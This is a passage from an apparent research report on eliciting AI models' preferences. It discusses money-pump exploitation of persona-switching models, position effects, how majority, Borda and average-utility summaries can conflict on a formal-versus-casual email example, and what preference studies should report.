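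The philosophical argument over whether circular preferences are irrational assumes that the preferences stay fixed. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on the subject, holds them constant throughout each series of trades. The majority voter meets this condition because the same votes decide every offer. A system that changes personas doesn't meet it, so its losses don't show that any persona is irrational.

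The book also requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance, because even a rational agent can be exploited by someone with more information. Such an agent can escape the standard version by refusing a swap that would lead to further losses, but a different series of offers still works. Suppose the majority voter holds a and can pay a small fee to keep it and end the trading. If it refuses to pay, it can swap a for b, which also ends the trading. If it refuses that too, it can swap a for c.

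At the last step, the majority would choose c over a. The second step is therefore a choice between b and c, and the majority would choose b. The first step is then a choice between b and a minus the fee, so the voter pays the fee to keep a, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

A fixed abc persona would refuse every offer and keep a. But if a new persona decided at each step, an abc persona at the first step would have a good reason to pay the fee as insurance, because later personas might give up a.

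How vulnerable real models are to such trades depends on the task. Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk, and found that the choices were almost perfectly transitive. But an option's position affected how strongly a model preferred it, which could change the choice when two investments were nearly equal. If a model picks whichever of two similar options comes first, a trader could keep it swapping without any cycle by always naming the new option first.

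Keeping one persona for a whole series of trades would prevent most of these losses, provided its preferences are consistent and it rarely makes errors. The system could also record its trades and refuse to pay for an option it gave up earlier. Tversky doubted that a rule must be irrational if it sometimes leads to cycles, since it may save effort and work well when nobody has designed the options to exploit it. But a trader who can test a model thousands of times may be able to design such options.

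### Comparing summaries of the same choices

Researchers often summarize a model's choices as a single ranking, but different methods can give opposite rankings. Suppose a company asks a model whether an email to a customer should be formal (a), neutral (b) or casual (c). With probability 26%, the model answers as a persona that strongly prefers formal emails (a score gap of 4). Otherwise, it answers as one that slightly prefers casual emails (a score gap of 0.5). These are the two graded personas from the earlier example.

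| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority relation | A cycle: formal beats neutral, neutral beats casual, and casual beats formal |
| Average choice share (Borda score) | Casual 0.503, neutral 0.500, formal 0.497 |
| Average utility | Formal 1.34, neutral 0.67, casual 0 |
| Ranking for each persona | Formal, neutral, casual (26%); casual, neutral, formal (74%) |

An option's Borda score depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the company adds a formal email with a spelling mistake, which each persona scores two points below the correct version. The shares become 0.625 for formal, 0.572 for neutral and 0.571 for casual. The new email reverses the order of the original three, although the model's choices between them haven't changed. The formal email gains most because it beats the misspelled version 88% of the time, while the other two beat that version only about 71% of the time.

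Average utility weights each persona's scores by how often the persona appears. It puts the formal email first because the less common persona has much larger score gaps. In the Bradley-Terry model, larger gaps mean more consistent choices, so this average treats consistency as strength of preference. Rescaling each persona's scores to run from 0 to 1 before averaging reverses the ranking, with averages of 0.26 for formal, 0.50 for neutral and 0.74 for casual. If the personas are deterministic, their choices can't be used to determine the right scale, because multiplying all of a persona's scores by ten would leave its choices unchanged.

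Both kinds of average assign each option a number, so apart from ties they always give a transitive order, even if every persona has circular preferences. A ranking produced this way is therefore no evidence that the model has one coherent preference.

Averaging the choice probabilities before applying the majority rule can make choices look more orderly than they were, though it doesn't guarantee a ranking. In Wasson and colleagues' averages, four of the five models had transitive majorities. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages didn't match the ranking from any of the twelve separate sets.

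Each summary measures something different. The majority relation predicts what a system will choose if it acts on the most likely answer. The Borda score gives the chance that an option beats a random rival from the list, which is useful if the list contains the alternatives people will face. Computing average utility requires choosing how to compare the personas' scores. A ranking for each persona preserves the disagreement, but pairwise answers alone may not be enough to identify the personas or their weights.

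### What to report

A report of a model's preferences should give the choice probability for every pair, with the number of answers and the margin of error. If it also gives the share of sets of three that are cyclic, it should note which of those cycles depend on near-ties.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and recommends using them to diagnose a trained system without inferring that the system has a stable utility function. Researchers should therefore state the model version, the exact wording, the temperature, whether the model reasoned before answering, and whether each answer came from a new conversation. They should show the results for each wording and option order before combining them.

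If the report includes a ranking, it should name the method, list all the options and explain how the researchers scaled any utilities. It should also state which explanations of a cycle the researchers tested, for example by comparing answers from separate and shared contexts. If the model will make decisions for people, readers need to know whether it will act on the most likely answer, a sampled answer or a vote among several.

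In the email example, a report could state that the model chose formal over neutral in 53.5% of answers, neutral over casual in 53.5%, and casual over formal in 54.1%. About 560 independent answers per pair would give at least a 95% chance of identifying the winner of any one pair. The report could then call these majorities a cycle, but without evidence about the personas behind the answers, it shouldn't claim that the model prefers casual emails or that its preferences are circular.
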